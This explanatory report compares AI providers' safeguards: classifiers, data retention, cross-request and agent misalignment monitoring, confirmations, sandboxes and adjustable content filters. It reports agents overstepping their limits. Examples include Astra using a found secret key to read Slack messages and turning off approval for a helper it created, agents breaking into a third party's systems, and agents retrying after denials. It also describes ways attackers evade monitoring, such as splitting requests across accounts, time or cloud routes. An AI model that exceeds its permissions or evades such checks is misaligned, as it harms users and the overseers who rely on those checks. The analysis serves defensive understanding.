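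Since September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer begins, to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards. The charge applies on every platform and covers biology, AI development and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. It doesn't charge for cyber blocks, which suggests that false alarms remain more common there.

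Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, but its developer documentation from late November names only Fable 5 and 5.1 when it explains blocks and retries. Fable 5.2 probably works the same way. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* repeats the earlier instructions for Bedrock almost word for word, so the arrangement has already carried over from one version to the next. An operator moving to 5.2 should still test what its software receives after a block.

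### The June suspension and the spread of new classifiers

Three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had to withdraw it everywhere it was offered. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass its cyber safeguards, and the US government learned of the report. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted configuration of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

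Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tried could match the one attack demonstration Fable had produced. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

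The 99% figure is for one known technique, so operators can't use it to predict how the classifier would do against a new one. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Coding is one of the main uses Anthropic and AWS sell Fable for, so even a small increase would affect many people whose work has nothing to do with security.

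The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day, while customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait for Anthropic to restore access. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, a developer's blog post, later listed the model as active in five AWS regions, up from two.

The episode also led Anthropic to start drafting a common jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the companies adopt it, a cloud provider and a developer could use the same criteria to decide which flaws need an urgent fix. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it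 confirms a jailbreak of the worst class, but the promise does not include a deadline for having them in place on each cloud platform.

A classifier update in August showed why such a deadline would be useful. Fable's biology classifier had been blocking a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts, produced new training examples and retrained it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, although dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether it misses more dangerous requests than the old one did.

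The new classifier went live on August 6 in Anthropic's apps and on its own API. Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry were due to get it later. In the meantime, a biologist could get an answer from a model in the Claude app but have the same question to the same model blocked on Bedrock.

In this case, cloud customers had the stricter safeguard, so the delay inconvenienced them. If Anthropic released an urgent fix for a serious jailbreak in the same order, cloud customers would temporarily have the weaker safeguard, and an attacker blocked in the Claude app could try Bedrock. Anthropic avoided that problem in June only because it had withdrawn Fable everywhere before the new classifier was ready.

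## Monitoring across many requests, and customers whose data is not kept

The extortionist who wants to break into the hospital can ask a series of smaller questions instead of asking for an exploit outright. They can ask one day how the hospital's login software checks passwords, and the next day which security tools record failed logins. A week later, they can use a different account to ask how administrators usually set up remote access. A real-time classifier may not block any of these conversations, because a student or a system administrator could ask the same questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, who told reporters that such questions may point to a cyberattack only when someone looks at them together.

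Other kinds of misuse also show up mainly as patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Hundreds of failed attempts from one account are hard to explain innocently, even though a single one would prove little. Similarly, someone who steals a bank's access key may send requests that look ordinary individually but don't resemble the bank's normal activity.

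A record of a user's earlier requests can make an attacker much easier to identify, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers ask a certain kind of question three times as often as other users. A user who asks one such question has about a 0.03% chance of being an attacker, so a provider that blocked users after one question would almost always be wrong. Each further question triples the odds. Ten questions multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 86%.

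That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. An honest person who asks one security question tends to ask more, and the tester hired by the hospital would ask the whole series. A provider can use a record to decide whom to look at, but it usually needs a person who can read the text or call the customer to distinguish the tester from the extortionist.

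Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider checks a request while processing it and then discards the text. It can still keep a tally of suspicious requests, as OpenAI does for ZDR customers' cyber activity. But the tally includes only requests that looked suspicious at the time, and the extortionist has worded each request to avoid looking suspicious. A provider that still has the text can reread the first question after seeing the fifth. When it discovers a new jailbreak, it can also search the past month's traffic for people who were already using it.

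### Anthropic's rule for its strongest models

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to stop offering its strongest models without data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The list includes versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic added the 5.2 versions on the day it released them.

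For these models, Anthropic or a cloud partner stores every prompt and answer for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer. The rule applies in Anthropic's apps, on its API, and on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic writes that these policies "follow the model," but unlike trained refusals, they are not built into the weights. Each company that runs a copy has to build the storage and decide who may read the stored prompts and answers.

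The rule changed nothing for people who use the Claude app on a consumer plan, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses that had arranged zero data retention (ZDR), either directly with Anthropic or through a cloud platform. To reassure them about the text it holds itself, Anthropic says that automated systems check the text by default and that staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after one of those systems has flagged it. It says that only a small group of approved reviewers has this access and that a tamper-proof log records each use.

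An attacker could exploit the 30-day retention window by spreading a campaign over three months. Anthropic may then never have more than a third of the campaign on record at once, unless an early step triggers a flag that lets it keep the records for longer.

Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so customers with ZDR can use it without any retained text. Its trained refusals of malicious security requests are comparatively weak, so under ZDR, stopping an attacker depends largely on the real-time classifiers, which run with or without retention. The exemption means that cross-request monitoring is weakest on a model that relies heavily on its other safeguards. Anthropic presumably accepts this because it considers Opus 5.5 less dangerous than Fable.

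### Who reads the stored text on Bedrock

Since June, AWS has changed how it applies Anthropic's rule. When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers could use it only after switching on a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS said in its launch post that the setting let Bedrock retain customers' data and share it with model providers, and that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS also warned customers in the post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, customers' text had stayed inside that boundary.

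In late November, AWS's *Data retention* described "provider_data_share" as a legacy setting that no longer makes Bedrock share anything with a developer. The current setting, "aws_review", lets AWS keep the text for up to 30 days and have its own staff review it, but Anthropic receives none of it. The same rule applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If a customer's setting is too strict for these models, Bedrock rejects the request with an error.

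AWS describes this review in two slightly different ways. In its early November guidance on abuse detection, AWS limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but on the retention page it writes that it may review text sent to Fable "on any request". A hospital considering sending patient records to Fable should ask AWS which description is binding.

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and later runs automated abuse detection on it. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. This protects more of the customer's privacy, but the extortionist's harmless-looking questions would probably not be stored if they went to Astra on Bedrock, whereas with Fable on Bedrock they would all be in storage when the suspicious one arrived. The size of this difference depends on how broadly the classifier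 flags traffic, which AWS does not disclose.

Anthropic's other routes keep the same text for about the same time, but in different hands:

| Route to Fable | Who holds the stored text | Where the customer switches storage on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | A workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | A workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | An account or project, separately in each region |
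| Google Cloud | Google | The customer's cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic | An Azure subscription |

The entry for Foundry is an inference. Anthropic says retained text stays within AWS for Bedrock customers and within Google Cloud for Google's customers, but it gives no location for Foundry, where Anthropic runs the Claude models. It also doesn't say who reviews flagged text on Google Cloud. Microsoft does both the monitoring and the review for OpenAI's models on Azure.

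Foundry also gives customers the least control over which models' data is kept. An Azure subscription is the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's services, and Anthropic does not normally offer ZDR in a subscription that can reach a Covered Model. A company that wants Fable for its programmers and Opus with ZDR for its lawyers therefore needs two subscriptions. On Bedrock it can run both from one account, because AWS applies retention separately to each model. Turning retention on for Fable does not make AWS store what the lawyers send to Opus 4.8. However, if Bedrock customers let AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores retained text in whichever region handled the request, which may not be the one their own rules require.

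### Why customers objected

The June rule upset customers who had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer never saw their text. In a critique published by Securosis, a security research firm, Chris Farris argued that AWS had given up its neutral position between companies and developers. He also pointed out that Anthropic is an American company, so US legal requests could reach European customers' stored text. This second point still applies after AWS's change of policy, because AWS is also American.

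US law requires health companies to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patient data for them. Many had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. In comments that InfoQ collected from Reddit, one person asked whether Anthropic would offer such a contract through Bedrock, and a German practitioner called the rule "a deal breaker". These are only a handful of comments, but anyone with a similar contract faced the same legal problem.

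The research and advisory firm Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated. It also noted that any supplier could switch to Fable overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. A bank that refused to use Fable might still have its text stored because one of its software suppliers had switched to the model.

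According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the Copilot menu that its own employees use because the retention rule conflicted with its internal zero-retention standard. It continued to sell the model on Foundry to customers, who can set their own standards. The internal removal suggests that the objection to the rule wasn't confined to banks and hospitals.

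Some complaints were about the launch rather than the rule. The Bedrock setting went live at the same minute as the model, without notice to customers' security teams. AWS also logged changes to the setting under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so alarms set for only the usual label would not go off if an employee turned it on, InfoQ reports. AWS later advised customers to put Fable in separate projects. Companies can also forbid the setting across their whole organisation. This control existed at launch, but AWS had barely publicised it.

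Anthropic replied that it needed the text for safety and would not train models on it. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Its willingness to risk sales for the sake of monitoring is some evidence that it believed its own argument, but not that the monitoring works. Anthropic did not publish how many attacks the stored text had helped it find.

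### Anthropic's exceptions

In early September Anthropic made two concessions. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a new arrangement that lets the customer hold the stored text. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) until EFS was ready.

Retention remains the default, and the temporary offer names only the Fable models and is limited to customers' own internal business applications. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which called this a reversal, therefore overstates the change. Makers of some products built on Claude can extend the offer to their business customers if Anthropic agrees. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies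 to subscribers who aren't enterprises. Anthropic continues to use its classifiers and enforce its rules under zero data retention (ZDR), and it can withdraw the arrangement, for instance after misuse.

In August, Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A few weeks later, its temporary offer allowed some customers to go without retention for months before the replacement was ready. Large banks have their own security teams, so the risk may be acceptable. But Anthropic had also given the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason for storing text, and a large bank's credentials are valuable to attackers.

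EFS works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon S3 account, under the customer's own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
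4. The customer's staff read the relevant text and decide whether the alert is a false alarm.

No Anthropic employee has to read anything. Customers can choose the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, but the cloud company bills for the storage. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and promises equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must also staff the alert queue. A bank that already watches for insider fraud can probably manage this, but a small software company with strict clients and no night shift may fall behind on the alerts.

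EFS entered public beta on November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). AWS promises ZDR to eligible Bedrock customers only until December 31, 2026, after which it will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says the programme plans to enable customer-held storage and keys. A Bedrock customer that cannot accept AWS holding its text has a few weeks to get these working, negotiate an extension or move its work to a model that is not on the Covered list.

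### OpenAI's attempt to monitor text it does not hold

According to its guide to API data controls, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default, for up to 30 days on most parts of the API, and these can contain prompts and answers. An ordinary Astra customer's text is therefore stored for about as long as an ordinary Fable customer's. But OpenAI offered ZDR for Astra from launch to eligible API customers, subject to approval, while Anthropic had withdrawn it for Fable 5 at that model's launch.

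Even with approval, ZDR does not cover all uses of OpenAI's API. OpenAI says that services for file storage, batch processing, fine-tuning (further training on the customer's examples) and running agents may store data regardless of what the customer has chosen. OpenAI also keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report. Consumers on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can't get ZDR, so OpenAI has the fullest record to monitor on the consumer route, and users have the least control over it.

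In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its checks for Zero Data Retention customers originally looked at each interaction separately. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to find patterns across interactions. The customer's text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems check related interactions for repeated probing, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI planned a second version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

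When the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the customer based on that signal. A customer that disagrees can investigate using its own records and, if it chooses, show OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI had promised a first rollout and a technical white paper in September. By late November, it listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its API data controls, required customers who use it to set up their own storage, and cited the white paper. So the system is no longer just a preview, at least for customers who meet the technical requirements. OpenAI does not require it for all ZDR customers, so some still have the older, request-by-request checks.

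The same guide weakens the contrast that OpenAI drew with rivals who require retention. After giving written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer in two ways. In one, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. In the other, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI can therefore suspend its ZDR promise to API customers for the most dangerous models or the most worrying customers. This seems a sensible safety measure, but a hospital's lawyers might read "zero" as a firmer commitment than it is.

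### Who gets the alert

Both companies analyse text in the customer's storage and leave any human review to the customer's own staff. The important difference is who learns of a suspicious pattern. OpenAI receives a short signal. Anthropic says EFS alerts go directly to the customer, and its announcement doesn't mention a parallel signal to Anthropic.

If a thief has stolen the bank's key, alerting the bank is the right response because the bank wants the thief out and can cancel the key. An alert is much less useful if the customer is the attacker, or is an operator that doesn't want to lose a paying user. Anthropic then relies on its real-time classifiers and whatever enforcement it can base on them. It also restricts ZDR and EFS to customers it considers eligible, which probably excludes most extortionists but could still admit a front company or a customer whose alerts are handled by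 a dishonest employee.

OpenAI's signal works better against dishonest customers, but it gives OpenAI little information. OpenAI may know that an account triggered a severe cyber alert without knowing whether the hospital had hired the person behind it. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible because security tools have long worked from derived signals, but thinks the hard part is verifying those signals. He also observed that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. Even a scheme sold as zero retention therefore needs a record somewhere, and if the customer keeps it, the customer also has to investigate.

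Customers need to know that software analysing their text isn't also copying it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technical guarantees that could help. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of a machine that the machine's owner can't look into, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its detectors quickly after a new jailbreak, and each change gives the customer new code to trust.

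Splitting an attack between routes would defeat much of this monitoring. Suppose the extortionist asks the first questions through the Claude app, the next through an operator on Bedrock and the last through one on Google Cloud. Anthropic would hold the first part, AWS the second and Google the third, each under the same 30-day rule. To connect the parts, the companies would have to exchange at least account details or warning signals. AWS could do so without breaking its promise not to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, but neither company has announced such an exchange for Fable.

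## Safeguards on agents that use tools

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model can't open a file or press a button by itself, so it depends on surrounding software, which developers call a harness. Suppose the hospital's IT office asks an agent to remove the accounts of staff who have left. The work runs as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a search of the staff database.
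2. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message asking for one particular action.
3. The harness carries out the action and returns the result.
4. The model picks the next action, and the loop continues until it reports that the job is done.

A bad tool call can do direct harm, such as deleting the account of a surgeon who is on shift, whereas a bad answer in a chat does nothing until somebody acts on it. Whoever runs the harness has the last chance to prevent this, in step 3. OpenAI runs the harness in ChatGPT and Codex, and operators run it for the tools they connect to the API. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers, "Your application still executes the tool".

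Most safeguards on agents are therefore software that somebody has to build and keep running. Besides sandboxes, they include confirmation steps, which hold an action until the user approves it, and stop mechanisms, which end a task that has gone wrong. Training can make a model more likely to ask for permission, but asking is useless if the harness can't pass the request to a person.

### OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, interface by interface

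OpenAI introduced misalignment monitoring for Astra's customers because an agent can do damage without a malicious user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents working on a hacking test had earlier broken into a third party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI concluded that a model with Astra's hacking skills needed safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as against criminal misuse.

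The monitor is a set of classifiers that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), its actions and the rest of the conversation. They look for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. In an example from OpenAI's simulation of Codex work, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. A misuse classifier would probably not have flagged this, since the user had asked for ordinary debugging.

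The monitor runs alongside the agent, which does not wait for approval before each step. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the task does not undo it.

The response to a detection depends on the interface. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI controls the interface, so it can pause the task, show the user what the monitor found and let the user decide whether to continue. The monitor stays on if the user continues. But according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the task may end permanently, without a detailed explanation, on mobile or under zero data retention.

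Operators build Astra agents on the Responses API, where each step usually arrives as a separate request. To stop a task, OpenAI has to recognise that the next request belongs to it. It can do this if the operator uses persisted reasoning, which carries the model's working from one request to the next; a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open; or OpenAI's compaction feature, which shortens long conversations. OpenAI can then block further steps, but the operator can't resume the conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that it has no screen of its own on which to show the end user the findings and ask whether to continue.

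Without any of these features, requests are stateless. Each one contains only the context the operator chose to send and has no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can examine the request and send an alert, but it can't assemble the agent's full history or tell which later requests belong to the same task, so it can't pause the task.

OpenAI excludes Chat Completions, an older and simpler interface, from the monitoring. According to OpenAI's developer guide, tool calling with Astra requires the Responses API, so the exclusion is consistent with the company's claim to monitor all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI's other safety checks still apply to Chat Completions.

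| Where Astra runs | Does OpenAI's monitor watch? | Can it stop the task? | Can the task resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, after the user reviews it |
| Responses API, linked requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responses API, stateless requests | Yes | No, it can only send alerts | The task never stops |
| Chat Completions | No | No | Not applicable |
| Azure and Bedrock | No coverage announced | No coverage announced | Not applicable |

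OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about whether stateless requests are monitored. The help page lists only linked requests, but the developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, also includes stateless ones, as does the system card. The guide is more detailed and probably right. An operator whose agent can delete records still has a good reason to link its requests, because with alerts alone the agent keeps running until somebody reads them.

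After a successful stop, the API returns an error, and OpenAI tells operators to send no further actions, keep their records and have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. Software that automatically retries every failed request would go against these instructions. A field in the alert shows that OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that execution stopped. For example, a deletion already running on the hospital's own server could continue.

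Alerts reach a company only if it has set up a webhook, an automatic message to a server it runs. Companies configure webhooks separately for API projects and for ChatGPT and Codex workspaces, and OpenAI counts Codex as API traffic when a programmer signs in with an API key. A company whose programmers sign in to Codex both with an API key and through a workspace needs both webhooks to see all its alerts. Under zero data retention, an alert may not include a reason, so the company has to work out what went wrong from its own logs.

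A flag doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The guides give no rate for false alarms or missed cases, so operators can't yet calculate how often an agent will stop partway through a task.

Coverage also depends on the model. OpenAI describes the monitoring as a safeguard for Astra models, which would include GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released on September 22, has the safeguards that OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 generation, so it probably lacks the monitoring. GPT-6 Sol may need it more than Astra does. In the test with a message board full of bad instructions, GPT-6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra in none. An operator who switches to a cheaper model should check whether the monitoring still applies.

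### Whether Azure and Bedrock have the same monitoring

Azure customers should assume they don't have OpenAI's monitor, because OpenAI can't see an agent's work there. Microsoft could run an equivalent. Its Azure OpenAI service includes Microsoft's own guardrails and abuse detection, but in its launch post for Astra, Microsoft doesn't mention an automatic check on whether an agent is following its user's instructions.

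The safeguards on Bedrock are less clear. OpenAI lists "safety" among the Responses API capabilities "currently supported or expected" there, but doesn't specify which safeguards it means. The list also includes stateful continuation, so Bedrock can apparently link the steps of a task. Someone would still have to run a monitor over those steps, and OpenAI leaves operational controls on Bedrock to AWS.

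AWS says its abuse detection looks for activity that violates its own terms or the model developer's. An agent that deletes the wrong staff accounts probably violates neither. AWS's offline analysis of flagged traffic would also come too late to prevent the deletion.

The uncertainty also applies to people who use ChatGPT Work or Codex with the copy of Astra on Bedrock. OpenAI warns that Codex's features may depend on whether someone signs in with ChatGPT, an OpenAI key or a Bedrock key. A company that relies on the monitor should ask whether it works with a Bedrock key before moving its programmers to Bedrock.

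### Asking the user before the agent acts

Confirmations can prevent mistakes that the monitor would catch too late. OpenAI built them into ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that could browse the web, run code and use a person's connected accounts. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

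ChatGPT agent also had Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email and banking if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This safeguard needed an app that could tell whether the user was still there. A model on an API gets this information only if the operator's software collects it.

OpenAI now offers this kind of work through newer products, including ChatGPT Work and its always-on agents, dots. Dots follow up on tasks across email, text messages and Slack, so they can't depend on a user watching them. They rely more on their confirmation policy, which OpenAI gave higher priority than the equivalent instructions in Codex.

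OpenAI also tested what happens when permissions change during a task. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which somebody explicitly changed a permission. They had more trouble inferring the limits over a series of tasks. They overstepped moderately in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe. The results suggest that operators of long-running agents should restate the limits from time to time, because permission for one task may not extend to a later one.

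An operator who uses Astra's computer-use feature through the API has to build the confirmation step. The model interprets the screen and proposes a click, and the operator's software performs it. If the click would pay an invoice, that software has to recognise the payment, hold it and show it to someone authorised to approve it. A written policy can make the model request approval more often, but holding the payment in software works even when the model does not request it.

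Operators can also make Astra ask less. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI offers sample prompts for customers who find the questions disruptive. One includes the line "You don't need user permission for reversible tasks" and discourages adding approval steps because of hypothetical risks. The samples still treat destructive actions as exceptions and leave approval until just before a change goes live. That is reasonable for a programmer who can reverse a bad edit, but the hospital would need a stricter rule because disabling a surgeon's account, though reversible, could delay an operation.

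Microsoft advises Azure customers to limit an agent's credentials, restrict it to approved resources and have a person review consequential actions before the agent takes them. The hospital could, for example, let its agent propose deletions but not give it the credentials to carry them out.

The approval setting also needs protection. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, a user asked Astra to create an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and published it. An operator can prevent an agent from turning off approval by keeping the setting where the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

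### Sandboxes in Codex and in an operator's own agent

Frequent confirmations are tiresome, and people who have approved many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. A sandbox reduces the number of requests because the agent can work freely inside it without reaching anything important. Codex combines its sandbox with Auto-review, in which a second model checks whether certain commands are safe when the agent tries to run them outside the sandbox. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

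In a test with the other safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol kept trying after a denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by repeating a similar command. Astra never did. Anyone building a similar check around an older model therefore needs software that enforces every denial, because the agent won't always stop when told to.

For its new product, dots, OpenAI added instructions to the reviewing model's policy, then tested the reviewer on artificial cases of six kinds, including data leaks, unwanted spending and misuse of passwords, with 30 cases of each. It also replayed 5,000 real requests from employees to measure how often the reviewer rejected them. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. An operator's reviewer would need similar tests on the operator's own tasks, since a hospital and a software company would accept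 different commands.

Without the Codex sandbox, an operator's own coding agent can reach whatever the operator's server can reach, unless the operator restricts it. In ChatGPT agent, OpenAI initially limited the command-line tool to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, and blocked the agent from some harmful websites. Both restrictions were part of the product, so an operator would have to build similar ones for its own agent.

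Codex probably keeps its sandbox when a customer runs the model on Bedrock. The software still runs on the programmer's computer, and OpenAI does not list the sandbox among the missing features. The list does include cloud configuration and policy management, so a company that used OpenAI's cloud service to set rules for all its programmers would have to find another way to enforce them.

Anthropic left production safeguards out of its agent tests. An operator building its own agent on Claude Opus 5.5 needs to know which of those safeguards come only with Claude Code and which also come with the API or a cloud platform.

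## Content filters that developers and cloud customers can change

Operators can't switch off the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run against work on weapons and hacking. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer adjustable content filters for more everyday harms, such as hate speech or sexual material. Like a real-time classifier, a content filter scores text and blocks it at a threshold. But it scores each harm category separately and converts the score to a level, such as low, medium or high, and the customer chooses the level at which each category is blocked.

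A low threshold is therefore the strict one, because it blocks text that scores low as well as everything above.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers who use the Gemini API can set five filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts. The "Block few" setting stops text only if it has a high probability of being harmful. "Block some" also stops text with a medium probability, "Block most" also stops text with a low probability, and "Off" blocks nothing.

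### A rude joke under each setting

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* demonstrates the filters with a harmless request. The system prompt tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In one sample result, the answer has a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium. The Off and Block few settings would let this answer through, but Block some and Block most would stop it. The user would then get nothing, because the filter deletes the answer without giving the model any feedback.

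The filter scores the model's answer, which can differ each time the same prompt is sent. In another of Google Cloud's samples, the same request produced an answer with a harassment probability of 0.0003, which passed at the strictest setting. An operator who tries each prompt only once can easily misjudge how often a threshold will block answers.

Filters can score text by how likely it is to belong in a harm category or by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. The Gemini API blocks text based only on probability, so it can let through serious content if the classifier gives it a low probability.

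Google Cloud customers can choose between two methods. The probability method works like the Gemini API, while the severity method blocks an answer if either its probability or its severity score reaches the threshold. Severity is the default for customers who set their filters in code. Both methods treat the toe-stubbing answer alike, because its severity is also medium (0.31). In another sample, the hate-speech probability is rated negligible (0.11) and the severity low (0.28). At Block most, those scores would cause the severity method to block the answer, but not the probability method.

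The same threshold can therefore have different effects depending on which Google service or interface a developer uses. In Google Cloud's web console, the filters use probability alone, so "Block most" is looser there than when it is set in code. The Gemini API is stricter in another way, because its filters check the user's input as well as the answer. Google Cloud's adjustable harm filters check only the answer, according to its *Safety (Responsible AI)*.

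### How Google's default became Off

In July 2024, the Gemini API by default blocked prompts and answers with a medium or higher probability of harm. In AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, developers could loosen the filters but not turn them off. The filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models on both the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google attributes this to "the model's inherent safety".

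Gemini's default settings used to include a content filter, but they now rely mostly on the trained model. A developer who had never changed the settings could therefore lose the filter by moving to a newer Gemini model. Google told developers in 2024 that the default suited most uses, and it still tells them that.

Google Cloud recommends its default setup for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", such as summarising a company's own invoices, and advises adding the adjustable filters to user-facing products. The operator of a public chatbot starts with the same default and has to know that Google advises adding the filters.

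It is safer for operators to set every threshold explicitly, since one of Google Cloud's code samples still labels medium as the default. Once Google Cloud releases a model version, it leaves that version's adjustable filter unchanged and changes the filter only for later versions. This makes blocking predictable, but operators keep any weakness in the filter until they change models. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain Fable's biology classifier in August without changing Fable.

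### What stays on

Turning the filters off doesn't make Gemini answer every request, because the filters don't change how the model itself behaves. If Gemini refuses a crime writer's request, turning a filter off won't produce an answer, because the refusal comes from the model's training. Google Cloud says its advanced models are designed to give safe answers without filters, but acknowledges that its models can still produce harmful ones, especially when a user explicitly asks for them.

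Customers also cannot turn off some filters. The Gemini API always blocks content that endangers children. Google Cloud has fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and a separate check that can stop the model from reproducing long passages of existing works. If its classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google Cloud may also log a customer's prompts for up to 30 days to investigate whether the customer broke its rules. The jailbreak filter is free, but on Google Cloud it is off by default.

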